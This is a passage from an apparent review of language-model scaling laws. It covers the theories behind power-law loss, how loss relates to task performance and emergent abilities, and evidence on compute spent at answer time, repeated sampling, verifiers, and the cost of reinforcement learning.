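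### Power laws without power laws in the data

The skill-frequency and context theories both derive the power law in the loss from power laws in the text. Barkeshli and colleagues showed that a transformer's loss can follow a power law even when its training data contains none. They built a random network of 8,192 points and about 53,000 links, generated sequences by moving repeatedly from a point to a randomly chosen neighbour, and trained a small transformer to predict the next point. The loss fell as a power law in both model size and amount of data.

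They then imitated real language more and more closely. In the simplest imitation, they chose each token using only the one before it. For the next two, they generated text with one- and two-layer transformers they had trained on educational web pages.

| Training sequences | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random walk on a random network | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Text generated from token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
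| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Educational web text | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

As the sequences became more like real language, the exponent for model size halved, while the exponent for data changed little after the first step. The complexity of language therefore seems to explain part of the slow improvement, at least in these very small models.

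### Too many features for the available space

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trace the power law to how models store information. A model of width m represents each token as a list of m numbers, and each feature it tracks, such as whether a noun is plural, as a direction in that m-dimensional space. At most m directions can be at right angles to one another, so a model with more than m features has to let some of them overlap. This is called superposition, and the overlapping features interfere with one another. The average squared overlap between two random directions is 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference. Liu, Liu and Gore found that superposition produced a power law for data with many different structures.

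*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) combines this with two other mechanisms. In one, layers that do similar work average out one another's errors, so the loss from limited depth falls as 1/depth. The other comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. As predictions become confident, softmax weakens the signal that drives learning, so the loss from incomplete training falls as the inverse cube root of training time.

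The number of parameters is proportional to width² × depth. If width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as the cube root of model size, so the exponent for model size is 1/3. The exponent for text is also 1/3 if each training step uses new text. Together they give a compute exponent of 1/6, or 0.167, so halving the reducible loss takes 2^6 = 64 times the compute. The measured compute exponents in the previous section ranged from 0.154 to 0.178.

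The match is impressive for a theory that uses no measurements of the text, but the evidence for its parts is uneven. In most of their fits, Liu and Gore fixed the exponents and adjusted only the constants, so these fits show that 1/3 is compatible with the data but do not rule out other values. When they let the exponent for training time vary in four Pythia models, it came out between 0.31 and 0.37. They acknowledge that the Pythia evidence on width and depth is weaker, because those models cover a limited range of sizes.

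### Where the predictions conflict

Liu and Gore expect the exponents to stay the same when the training text changes, while the other theories predict that they depend on the data. Cagnetta and colleagues predict different exponents for TinyStories and WikiText, but the difference of 0.044 is only about 1.6 times its standard error. The model-size exponent changes much more across the sequences Barkeshli and colleagues used, which is stronger evidence against fixed exponents.

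Liu and Gore suggest that both sides may be right about different stages of training. Early on, a model spreads probability over many tokens, and the exponents depend on the data. Later it concentrates probability on a few tokens, and the one-third law applies. This could explain why the exponents of Cagnetta and colleagues are below Chinchilla's. It could also explain why the artificial sequences don't follow the law. Even a perfect model of the token-pair text could never become very confident, because its loss would be about 5.4 nats per token, compared with an estimated 3.2 for the real web text.

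Training on repeated text is another way to test these theories. In the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, a second pass over the same text cannot make weaker links detectable, because the chance fluctuations in the sample stay the same. Liu and Gore argue that training steps matter more than fresh text once a collection is large and varied enough. Lovelace and colleagues found that repetition caused overfitting, which supports Cagnetta's theory for small collections but does not settle the question for collections of trillions of tokens.

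### Changing the exponent or only the constant

A method that lowers the constant in front of the power law saves the same factor of compute at every scale, while one that raises the exponent saves a larger factor as training runs grow. For example, if a new method raised the compute exponent from 0.15 to 0.18, halving the reducible loss would take 47 times the compute instead of 102. The factor saved would grow tenfold with every millionfold increase in the compute the old method needs. Each added unit of compute would still reduce the loss by less than the one before.

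*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) calls it conventional wisdom that architectural changes generally affect only the constant. Gundlach and colleagues found this for most of the changes they tested. When they took a modern transformer and reversed four improvements made since 2017, the exponent barely changed. Replacing SGD, a basic optimizer, with the more elaborate Adam also seemed to change only the constant.

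The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate it to about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. They account for a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain comes from the switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. The Chinchilla rule also saves more compute at larger scales, but it does so by correcting a misallocation that grows with scale, not simply by raising the exponent.

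The evidence for a steeper slope comes from models with at most 29 million parameters, and Kaplan and colleagues had earlier found similar exponents for the two designs. Gundlach and colleagues also subtracted the same floor, 1.9 nats, from both sets of losses. If LSTMs level off at a higher loss, for instance because they use distant text less well, then part of the apparent difference in slope comes from using the same floor for both.

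Poor tuning can also create a false difference in slope. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that small models are much more sensitive than large ones to training settings such as the learning rate. Trying 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size revealed no scaling law, and finding an accurate one took 256 combinations. If researchers tune a new design too little, its small models will fall further short of their best performance than its larger ones, so the curve will look too steep.

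The choice of optimizer might also change the exponent. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) studied a simplified regression model whose data had statistics similar to those of language. The exponent for model size was 0.12 with ordinary gradient descent and 0.31 with natural gradient descent, which adjusts each step to the shape of the problem. With the higher exponent, halving the loss would take about 9 times as many parameters instead of about 320 times as many. They leave open whether the result holds for large language models.

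The gains measured in actual language models are much smaller. Ferbach and colleagues found a 1.4-fold saving in compute over AdamW. Even if that whole saving had grown from nothing across their 3,000-fold range of compute, the exponent would be only about 4% higher, for example 0.161 instead of 0.154.

The random walks of Barkeshli and colleagues show more clearly that the exponent can depend on the method. A program that counts how often each point follows another has an excess loss that falls as 1/D, where D is the amount of data, so its exponent is 1. The transformer's exponent was only 0.75 on the same kind of data. The comparison favours the counting program because it is designed to use only the latest point, whereas the transformer has to learn that only this point matters.

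Built-in knowledge also helps in other fields. *Coupled Scaling* cites work in which building in the symmetries of the problem changed the exponents for models of the forces between atoms. It also cites work in which convolutional networks improved faster than transformers on artificial languages with a nested structure, because the convolutional design matched that structure. Cagnetta and colleagues take the convolutional result as a hint that some undiscovered design could have larger exponents on natural language too.

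The most direct challenge to fixed exponents in language models is a 2026 experiment by Wang and colleagues, also cited in *Coupled Scaling*. They ran the middle layers twice in a transformer that activates only some of its parameters for each token. Its loss fell more steeply with added compute than that of an ordinary version with nearly the same size and compute per token. Liu and Gore predict that looping layers this way will change only the constants. If the steeper slope persists in much larger models, at least part of the slow improvement comes from the design of current transformers rather than from the text.

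## Experiments linking prediction error to success at tasks

At Chinchilla's size, ten times the training compute lowers the loss by only about 0.08 nats per token. The value of that fall depends partly on how many tokens in a row the model has to get right. The probability of producing one exact answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the answer has n tokens and the model's average loss on them is ℓ nats, that probability is

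P = e^(−nℓ)

Suppose the loss on the answer's tokens falls by 0.08 nats, from 0.10 to 0.02:

| Length of answer | Chance of success at a loss of 0.10 | Chance of success at a loss of 0.02 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 token | 90% | 98% |
| 10 tokens | 37% | 82% |
| 50 tokens | 0.7% | 37% |

The one-token answer hardly improves, while the 50-token answer becomes 55 times more likely. But when average loss on text falls by 0.08 nats, loss on the tokens of a particular answer may fall by a different amount. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points out that training loss is an average over all tokens in all documents, and some documents are much easier to predict than others. We can learn how this average relates to success at tasks only through experiments.

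### Equal loss and similar abilities

Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text. About every 43 billion tokens, they tested each model on 12 sets of questions, ranging from reading comprehension to school mathematics. On each test, all three models' scores followed the same curve when plotted against loss. They then trained 28 smaller models on different amounts of text and found the same pattern. A small model trained on more text did as well as a larger one trained on less, provided their losses were equal.

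*Small-Scale Experiments* reports the same for much smaller models, with 4 million to 268 million parameters, on six multiple-choice tests. Models with equal loss had similar scores even when the researchers chose the width and depth of the networks at random. A design that needs less compute to reach a given loss therefore needs less compute to reach the matching abilities, even if nobody can predict what those abilities will be.

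The relationship between a model's loss on general text and its loss on the correct answers to test questions holds only while the training text stays the same. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used more than 6,000 saved copies of models to find out what changes this relationship. Changing the training text had a large effect, while model size, the optimizer's settings and the choice between Llama and Mamba had little. Llama is a transformer, and Mamba replaces the transformer's attention mechanism with a running summary of the text so far.

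In all these cases the relationship roughly followed

task loss = E_task + K·(text loss − E_text)^κ

where E_task and E_text are floors, and K and κ are fitted constants. If the reducible loss on text falls as C^(−g), the reducible loss on the task falls as C^(−κg). So the slow exponent for text carries over unchanged only if κ is 1. If κ is larger, the task improves faster than the text loss does.

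Two models trained on different text can therefore have the same loss but different abilities. A developer can also improve a model at some tasks by choosing better training text without lowering the model's average loss, and a curve of loss against compute would not show that gain.

### Different curves for different tasks

Even with the training text fixed, a lower loss does not guarantee a better score. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. They found that performance changed linearly with a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential, on only 18 tasks (39%). On some of the other 28, models got worse as the loss fell, or got better and then worse. On others, performance showed no trend, was too noisy to reveal one, or followed an S-shaped curve.

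When scores on a multiple-choice test follow an S-shaped curve, they start near the level of guessing and barely rise at first, so early scores are a poor basis for predicting later ones.

Some of the irregularity comes from the experiments rather than the tasks. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, showed no trend in one group of models with up to a billion parameters because their losses covered too narrow a range. A trend appeared in another group whose losses varied more. On CommonsenseQA, scores improved steadily in one study but went up and down in another, where the questions had fewer answer options. Lourie and colleagues also caution that all their data come from two projects and that better measurement might make the curves more regular. Their 39% is best read as the share of tasks on which small experiments of this kind give a usable forecast, not the share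 that improve with scale.

### The debate over sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) drew attention to the most dramatic of these curves. It defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and collected dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of compute and then rose well above it.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute at which it appeared (FLOP) |
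|---|---|---:|---:|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3×10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1×10^23 |
| MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1×10^23 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5×10^24 |

The Word in Context benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM, a larger model with a similar design, later succeeded. The amount of training compute needed for a task also varies between models. Google's LaMDA needed about 10^23 FLOP for simple arithmetic, roughly five times as much as GPT-3.

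*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2023 argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that such jumps might be an artifact of the choice of score. An exact-match score gives no credit for an answer that is almost right. In the table of answer lengths above, the loss falls by the same 0.08 nats in every row, but only success on the 50-token answer seems to appear suddenly. A smoother measure, such as the probability of each token, would show steady progress.

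Wei and colleagues had already conceded part of this. On six tasks with apparent jumps, they found that the loss on the right answers improved in small models while the scores were still near chance. But they pointed out that jumps also occur on tests where the model only has to pick a category, so a lack of partial credit for long answers can't fully explain them.

Du and colleagues tested the objection that thresholds in accuracy come from all-or-nothing scoring. On MMLU, their models' accuracy stayed at chance level until the training loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. The probability the models gave to the correct option, which is a continuous measure, started to rise at the same point. The Brier score had begun to improve earlier, but that can happen without any gain in knowledge, because a model that spreads its probability evenly over four options gets a better Brier score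 than one that puts high probability on a random option.

Some jumps may have a structural cause. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. Jumps can also be partly due to chance. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), training runs that differ only in random seed can split into two groups with very different scores, although the average over many runs changes gradually.

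The choice of score explains some of the jumps in task success, but not all. On a task with a real threshold, adding compute doesn't improve performance for a long time, then improves it a great deal. Returns to compute increase over that stretch, but only on that task.

### Flat scores on knowledge tests

Performance on a task can look as though it has hit a ceiling when models are still below the threshold for that task. Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested two older families of open models, OPT and Pythia, with 70 million to 30 billion parameters. Accuracy on mathematics questions from MMLU stayed at 19% to 20% while the OPT models grew 240-fold and their loss fell from 3.1 to 2.1. Over the same range, accuracy on arithmetic rose from 2.4% to 31%. Marín concludes that for knowledge tests, there is little point in making these models larger than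 one or two billion parameters.

The earlier results suggest a simpler explanation, that the models were too small. Each Pythia model trained on 300 billion tokens, so the largest one in the study used about 1.2×10^22 FLOP. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla models with about that much compute also did no better than guessing on MMLU. They found that the versions that clearly beat chance used 30 to 50 times as much.

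The loss figures fit this explanation. If they are losses on the correct answers, as Marín's formula suggests, the typical probability of the right answer rose from 4.5% to 12%. An even guess among four options would give it 25%. The larger models had therefore improved, but not yet enough to expect higher accuracy.

The measurements also have a problem. Marín tested 250 questions, and all the models scored below the 25% expected from guessing. A model could score this low by nearly always picking the same letter, if that letter is seldom right in the question set. In a separate experiment in the same paper, two of the OPT models scored 50% and 44% on MMLU before any intervention. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which could be due to a very small sample.

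Marín ran the experiments in January 2024 and warns that newer models are considerably more complex and that other model families may behave differently. The study is reasonable evidence that loss can fall for a long time before a score changes, but weak evidence that the score would never have changed.

### Attainable scores for a given amount of compute

Newer models score much higher. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses results for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score a developer can realistically expect from a given amount of compute in pretraining, the main stage of training on text. The models had also been through post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or solve particular kinds of problem.

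For each test, they fitted a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute and placed it so that 98% of models scored below it. This leaves out a few unusually high results, which may be errors or lucky exceptions. These are the estimates at 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute:

| Test | What it covers | Attainable score |
|---|---|---:|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% |
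| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder version of MMLU | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hardest competition problems in the set | 54% |
| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42% |

Zhang and colleagues then fitted the curves to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On BBH, MMLU-Pro, MuSR and GPQA, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%, so the relationship between pretraining compute and the best attainable score was stable. In mathematics, newer models did better than the old curve predicted, so developers got more from the same pretraining compute. The check on all six tests covered less than a year of releases, up to March 2025, and only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

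Post-training explains part of the difference between tests. Models without it scored close to the best attainable score on MMLU-Pro but far below it in mathematics and instruction following, where a model with more pretraining compute often scored lower than one with less. The best scores after post-training rose much more consistently with compute.

Both the logistic formula and the more flexible curve that Zhang and colleagues tried level off by construction, so the fitted curves' flattening at high compute is no evidence of a ceiling below 100%.

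### Small errors over long tasks

All of these tests use fairly short questions. Sinha and colleagues argue that short questions give a misleading picture of progress, because small gains in accuracy compound over a long task. By the formula given earlier, a model with step accuracy p has a 50% chance of completing a task of H = ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, if its steps succeed independently and it never repairs a mistake.

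If errors are independent and any error fails the task, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. With 99.9% accuracy, this task length, H, is about 693 steps. The second model would score only 0.9 percentage points higher on a test of single steps, but it can complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. For small error rates, H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles H.

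Sinha and colleagues suggest that the length of the tasks a model can complete may be a better indicator of its economic value than its accuracy on short questions, since employers usually pay people for their time. If so, further investment in compute could be worthwhile even when test scores barely improve.

The task designed to test this needs neither planning nor outside knowledge. The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The experiment used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. The models were told to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning.

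All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, so a one-step test would barely have distinguished them, but the larger models kept the total correct for many more turns. The benefit of size did not seem to shrink, although Sinha and colleagues declined to fit a scaling law with at most four sizes per family. Their chart shows model size, not compute. If training text grows in proportion to size, a model with eight times the parameters takes 64 times the compute to train, so a steady benefit from size could still mean diminishing returns to compute.

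Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. If its accuracy per turn had been constant, it would have been at most about 95.5%. But the model was nearly perfect at the start, so its accuracy per turn must have dropped along the way.

Sinha and colleagues tested why accuracy falls over many turns by rewriting the record of the model's earlier answers. When every earlier answer was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which they attributed to the length of the text. When they inserted wrong answers, accuracy fell further, and it kept falling as they added more. Larger models were more accurate over long text but were still affected by past mistakes. Even models with over 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, got worse after a faulty one. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not get worse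 after a faulty history.

The formula is therefore too optimistic for models that answer immediately if p is measured on single steps. It can also be too pessimistic, because in many real tasks a model can detect and undo a mistake. Sinha and colleagues describe success at their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks, because real-world tasks involve many possible actions and often more than one good plan.

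### What longer tasks cost in compute

The formula gives the task length for a given step accuracy but not the compute needed to reach that accuracy. One way to fill the gap is to assume that step error falls at the same rate as the reducible loss in the original Chinchilla law, as C^(−0.154). The result is conditional on that assumption, since Sinha and colleagues did not measure such an exponent. For a model that starts at 99% accuracy, it gives:

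| Compute (multiple of starting amount) | Step accuracy | Steps completed half the time | Steps gained per added unit of compute |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 99.00% | 69 | |
| 10 | 99.30% | 98 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 99.51% | 141 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 99.65% | 200 | 0.07 |

Every tenfold increase in compute makes the task about 1.4 times longer. Each row adds more steps than the last, so the curve bends upwards on a logarithmic compute axis. But each added unit of compute brings only about a seventh as many steps as in the row before. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy would take about three million times the compute.

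The true exponent could well be larger than 0.154, although returns per unit of compute would still diminish unless it reached 1. If κ in the formula of Mayilvahanan and colleagues were 2 for a task, and step error followed the task's reducible loss, the exponent would double to 0.308 and ten times the compute would double the task length. Checking could have a similar effect. If a model reviewed each step, and the share of errors it missed also fell as C^(−0.154), the remaining errors would fall as C^(−0.308). Training on the relevant kind of task could also reduce step errors much faster than it reduces the average loss on text.

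A floor on step error would have the opposite effect. If one step in a thousand fails however much compute is used, perhaps because the instructions are ambiguous, a model that cannot repair mistakes will never have better than a 50% chance of finishing a 693-step task.

Data on real tasks suggest that an exponent of 0.154 is too low. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as Forethought estimates, that exponent implies that the tasks models can complete become about 1.5 times as long each year. The time horizons measured by the research organisation METR, which Sinha and colleagues cite as doubling every seven months, grew about 3.3 times a year. Either step errors on those tasks fall faster with compute than the loss does, or developers have found improvements that help more with long tasks than with predicting text.

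## Experiments with more compute at the time of answering

METR's time horizons have probably grown so quickly partly because developers now let a trained model do much more computation on each question. In experiments that vary this amount, the input is inference compute, and the output is usually accuracy or the share of problems solved.

The simplest way to use more compute on an answer is to have the model write out its reasoning first. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so ten times as much reasoning takes roughly ten times as much compute. A developer can also sample many separate answers and choose one by a vote or with a checker, such as a program that tests code. Game-playing systems search through the possible continuations of a position. Several agents (copies of a model that can use tools) can divide a task.

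### The o1 chart

OpenAI drew wide attention to this kind of scaling in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. The chart mentioned earlier, from *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), shows accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, rising roughly linearly with the logarithm of inference compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axis, but the philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), reads it as covering a factor of about 100, and accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% over that range. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore added about 30 percentage points.

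The extra computation also takes time. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results*, o1 spent 70 hours on 400 puzzles that GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes.

OpenAI also had o1 answer each AIME problem many times. A single answer was right 74% of the time, and a vote among 64 answers was right 83% of the time. When a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 answers, the top one was right 93% of the time. On the science test GPQA Diamond, voting raised accuracy only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and accuracy on the biology questions fell slightly.

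### Many attempts at one problem

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Coverage, or pass@k, is the average of this chance over a set of problems. For a single problem, the k-th attempt adds p(1 − p)^(k−1) to the chance, which is less than the previous attempt added.

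Problems differ in difficulty, and this slows the gains further. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that the formula overstates coverage if one simply inserts the average success rate. When success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the share of problems still unsolved eventually falls as a power law, k^(−α). A small α means that the model rarely solves many of the problems. The last column of this table uses α = 0.5:

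| Attempts | Success rate 1% on every problem | Success rate 10% on every problem | Success rates vary, averaging 10% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 45% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | 80% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 93% |

In the last column, halving the unsolved share eventually takes four times as many attempts. Measurements on language models follow a similar pattern. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) cites work by Brown and colleagues in which coverage on mathematics, code and formal proofs grew roughly as a power law in the number of attempts.

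Coverage can't include problems that a model never solves. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled 32 runs of GPT-5 with runs of other models and estimated that repeated attempts would leave over 30% of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, unsolved. This limit applied only to those models, and better training can raise the share of problems within reach.

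### Choosing among the answers

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the model's answers is right, but a user needs to know which one is right. In some fields, a proof checker or software tests can identify it. Without such a check, a common method is voting, which selects the model's most frequent answer.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time, one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and various other answers the rest of the time. Ten attempts will include the right answer 97% of the time. But in a vote among the attempts, the wrong answer becomes more likely to win as the number of attempts grows, so a large vote does worse than a single attempt. If the two percentages were swapped, a large vote would almost always be right. The accuracy of voting therefore levels off at the share of problems on which the model's most frequent answer is right. Bay and Yearick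 find that a few dozen attempts are enough to reach that level.

Making more attempts at a problem can help a model find a correct answer without helping it choose that answer. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), doubling the number of attempts from 8 to 16 raised the share of geometry problems with at least one correct attempt from 60.3% to 68.9%. The accuracy of the final answer, chosen with the help of a trained verifier, stayed at about 38%.

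An unreliable checker sets a limit of its own. Suppose it accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones, and the system keeps trying until the checker accepts something. The accepted answer is then right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)·f)

If f is 5%, this is 69% for a problem with p = 10%, but only 17% for one with p = 1%. More attempts don't change either figure. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) cites a similar published result that a verifier's errors limit the gains from resampling.

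OpenAI's programming results show how much a model's score can depend on selecting the best of its candidate programs. A version of o1 trained further on programming attempted the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with 50 submissions allowed per problem. Submitting candidates at random would have scored 156 points on average, while selecting them using test cases and a learned scoring function scored 213. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the model scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The model could therefore write programs good enough for a gold medal, but the selection method could not reliably identify them.

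### Larger models and longer reasoning

Inference compute also depends on the size of the model. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, the September 2026 study with the addition problems mentioned earlier, measured separately how large a problem a model can solve and how many tokens it uses. It tested five models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, all trained to imitate the larger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The models added numbers, checked whether brackets matched, decided whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, and looked up items in a list. The largest problems had 500 items.

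The chance of success fell roughly exponentially with problem size n:

p(n) = p_end + (p_start − p_end)·e^(−n/ν)

Here p_start and p_end are the success rates for the smallest and largest problems, and ν, the study's measure of capability, sets how slowly success declines. On addition, ν rose from about 26 for the smallest model to 364 for the largest, a 14-fold gain for 47 times the parameters. The fitted exponent was 0.69, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 0.85, and the estimates for the other three tasks were also below 1.

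The larger models did not use systematically fewer tokens to reach a right answer. A model with twice the parameters needs about twice the operations per token, so the 1.61-fold gain in problem size on addition, mentioned earlier, requires about twice the compute for the same problem.

These results cover only one family of models, and only tasks that a short computer program can do perfectly. The largest model was built on Llama and the others on Qwen, which may distort the comparison.

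Longer reasoning doesn't always help either. The study cites experiments on mathematics and logic in which accuracy sometimes fell as the reasoning got longer.

### Trading training for inference

A developer can often reach the same performance with more training and less inference, or the reverse. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this tradeoff in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method that learns by playing against itself and searches through possible moves before each turn. On the largest board, Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions per move. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the inference compute needed for a given playing strength by a factor of about 15, until the search was down to a single position.

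Jones was surprised that the small amount of computation used during play could substitute for training so easily. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might arise.

The best mix of training and inference depends on how much people use the model, because a developer pays for training once and for inference with every answer. In Hex, 1% more training compute saves about 1.18% of inference compute. If language models followed the same rate, and each operation cost the same in training and inference, the lowest total cost would come from spending about 85% as much on inference over the model's lifetime as on training. Heavier use would justify more training and less computation per answer.

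Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, studied the trade in language models by adding repeated attempts to the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + G/k^γ

L is now the average of −ln(pass@k) on a task, k is the number of attempts, and G and γ are fitted constants. Inference takes 2Nk operations per token, where N is the number of parameters in the model. The compute for one attempt by a model with 70 billion parameters is enough for 10 attempts by a model with 7 billion, or 100 by one with 700 million.

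The researchers fitted the formula to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, tested on eight tasks. When inference compute was counted, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Models they trained this way did better than Chinchilla-style models with the same training and inference compute, and the advantage remained after fine-tuning. Frontier models are far larger, so the exact ratios may not apply to them.

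The result also depends on someone being able to recognise a right answer, because pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds a similar condition in a simplified mathematical model, where extra attempts are worth more than extra training only if the reward model that scores the answers is good and the task is easy enough.

### The cost of solving open problems

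Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark shows what this kind of scaling costs on hard research problems. It consists of 68 conjectures posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, so the difficulty lies in producing a right answer rather than recognising one.

In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, which raised the total to five problems at a cost of over $220,000.

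Because of a pricing error, the main run provides a result at an intermediate level of spending. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that their software charged Astra at about half its real price, so each failed attempt in that run cost $545 to $572. Astra also solved a third problem for $405, but it doesn't count towards the official score because it cost more than $300. At real prices, Astra solved three problems in the run for a total of about $37,000.

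| Attempts by GPT-6 Astra | Problems solved | Total cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One per problem, up to $300 | 2 | about $20,000 | about $10,000 |
| One per problem, up to about $570 | 3 | about $37,000 | about $12,000 |
| All attempts | 5 | over $220,000 | over $44,000 |

Astra solved two problems with the first $20,000 and two more with the last $183,000 or so. Returns fell steeply, but this comparison is based on very few solutions, and some of the later money was spent on problems Astra had already solved.

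Astra's success rate varied widely between problems. It solved one problem in all six attempts, at $47 to $271 per attempt, and another in all four. It solved three more in only some attempts (two of four, one of three and one of three). All 172 attempts at 56 other problems failed. Repeated attempts mattered mainly for the three problems that Astra solved only some of the time.

Astra could also delegate work to subagents, but there is little evidence that this helped. Adamczewski and Bloom report that on another collection of open conjectures, agents that could delegate were no more accurate than a basic agent with minimal tools.

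By 29 October 2026, a total of 17 problems had been solved, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. At least some of the problems Astra failed to solve were therefore within reach of AI, and its failures on them reflected the model version, the set-up or the budget.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning and inference costs

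Reasoning models learn to use long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning, so their gains come from extra training as well as extra inference. Ord compared the two using a second panel of the o1 chart, which showed accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning. A hundredfold increase in that compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, a slope roughly half that for inference. Ord concludes that matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chart for o3, the next major model in the series, showed a similar slope, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

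Scaling up reinforcement learning was still worthwhile at first because it used so little compute. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in compute for reinforcement learning raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the amount used for pretraining. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord therefore expects most further gains from this approach to come from longer reasoning, which requires more compute for every answer.

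Ord estimates that a larger jump, like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, would need about a million times the current amount of reinforcement learning, but this estimate is less certain. It assumes that 100 times the pretraining compute is worth about 1,000 times the inference compute, which Ord attributes to Jones and Epoch AI. Jones's own rate gives only 15² = 225 times, which would reduce the million to about 50,000. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* projects that growth in reasoning training will slow to about fourfold a year once it catches up with total training compute. At that pace, a 50,000-fold increase would take about eight years and a millionfold increase about ten.

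Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that adding inference often seems more efficient than adding reinforcement learning for tasks a model can already solve with more inference. But it questions how well the evidence supports the 10,000-fold figure, because the charts have few points, the o1 chart has no numbers on its compute axis, and better methods can change the slope. In one comparison at much smaller scales, a newer reinforcement-learning method had more than twice the slope of an older one.

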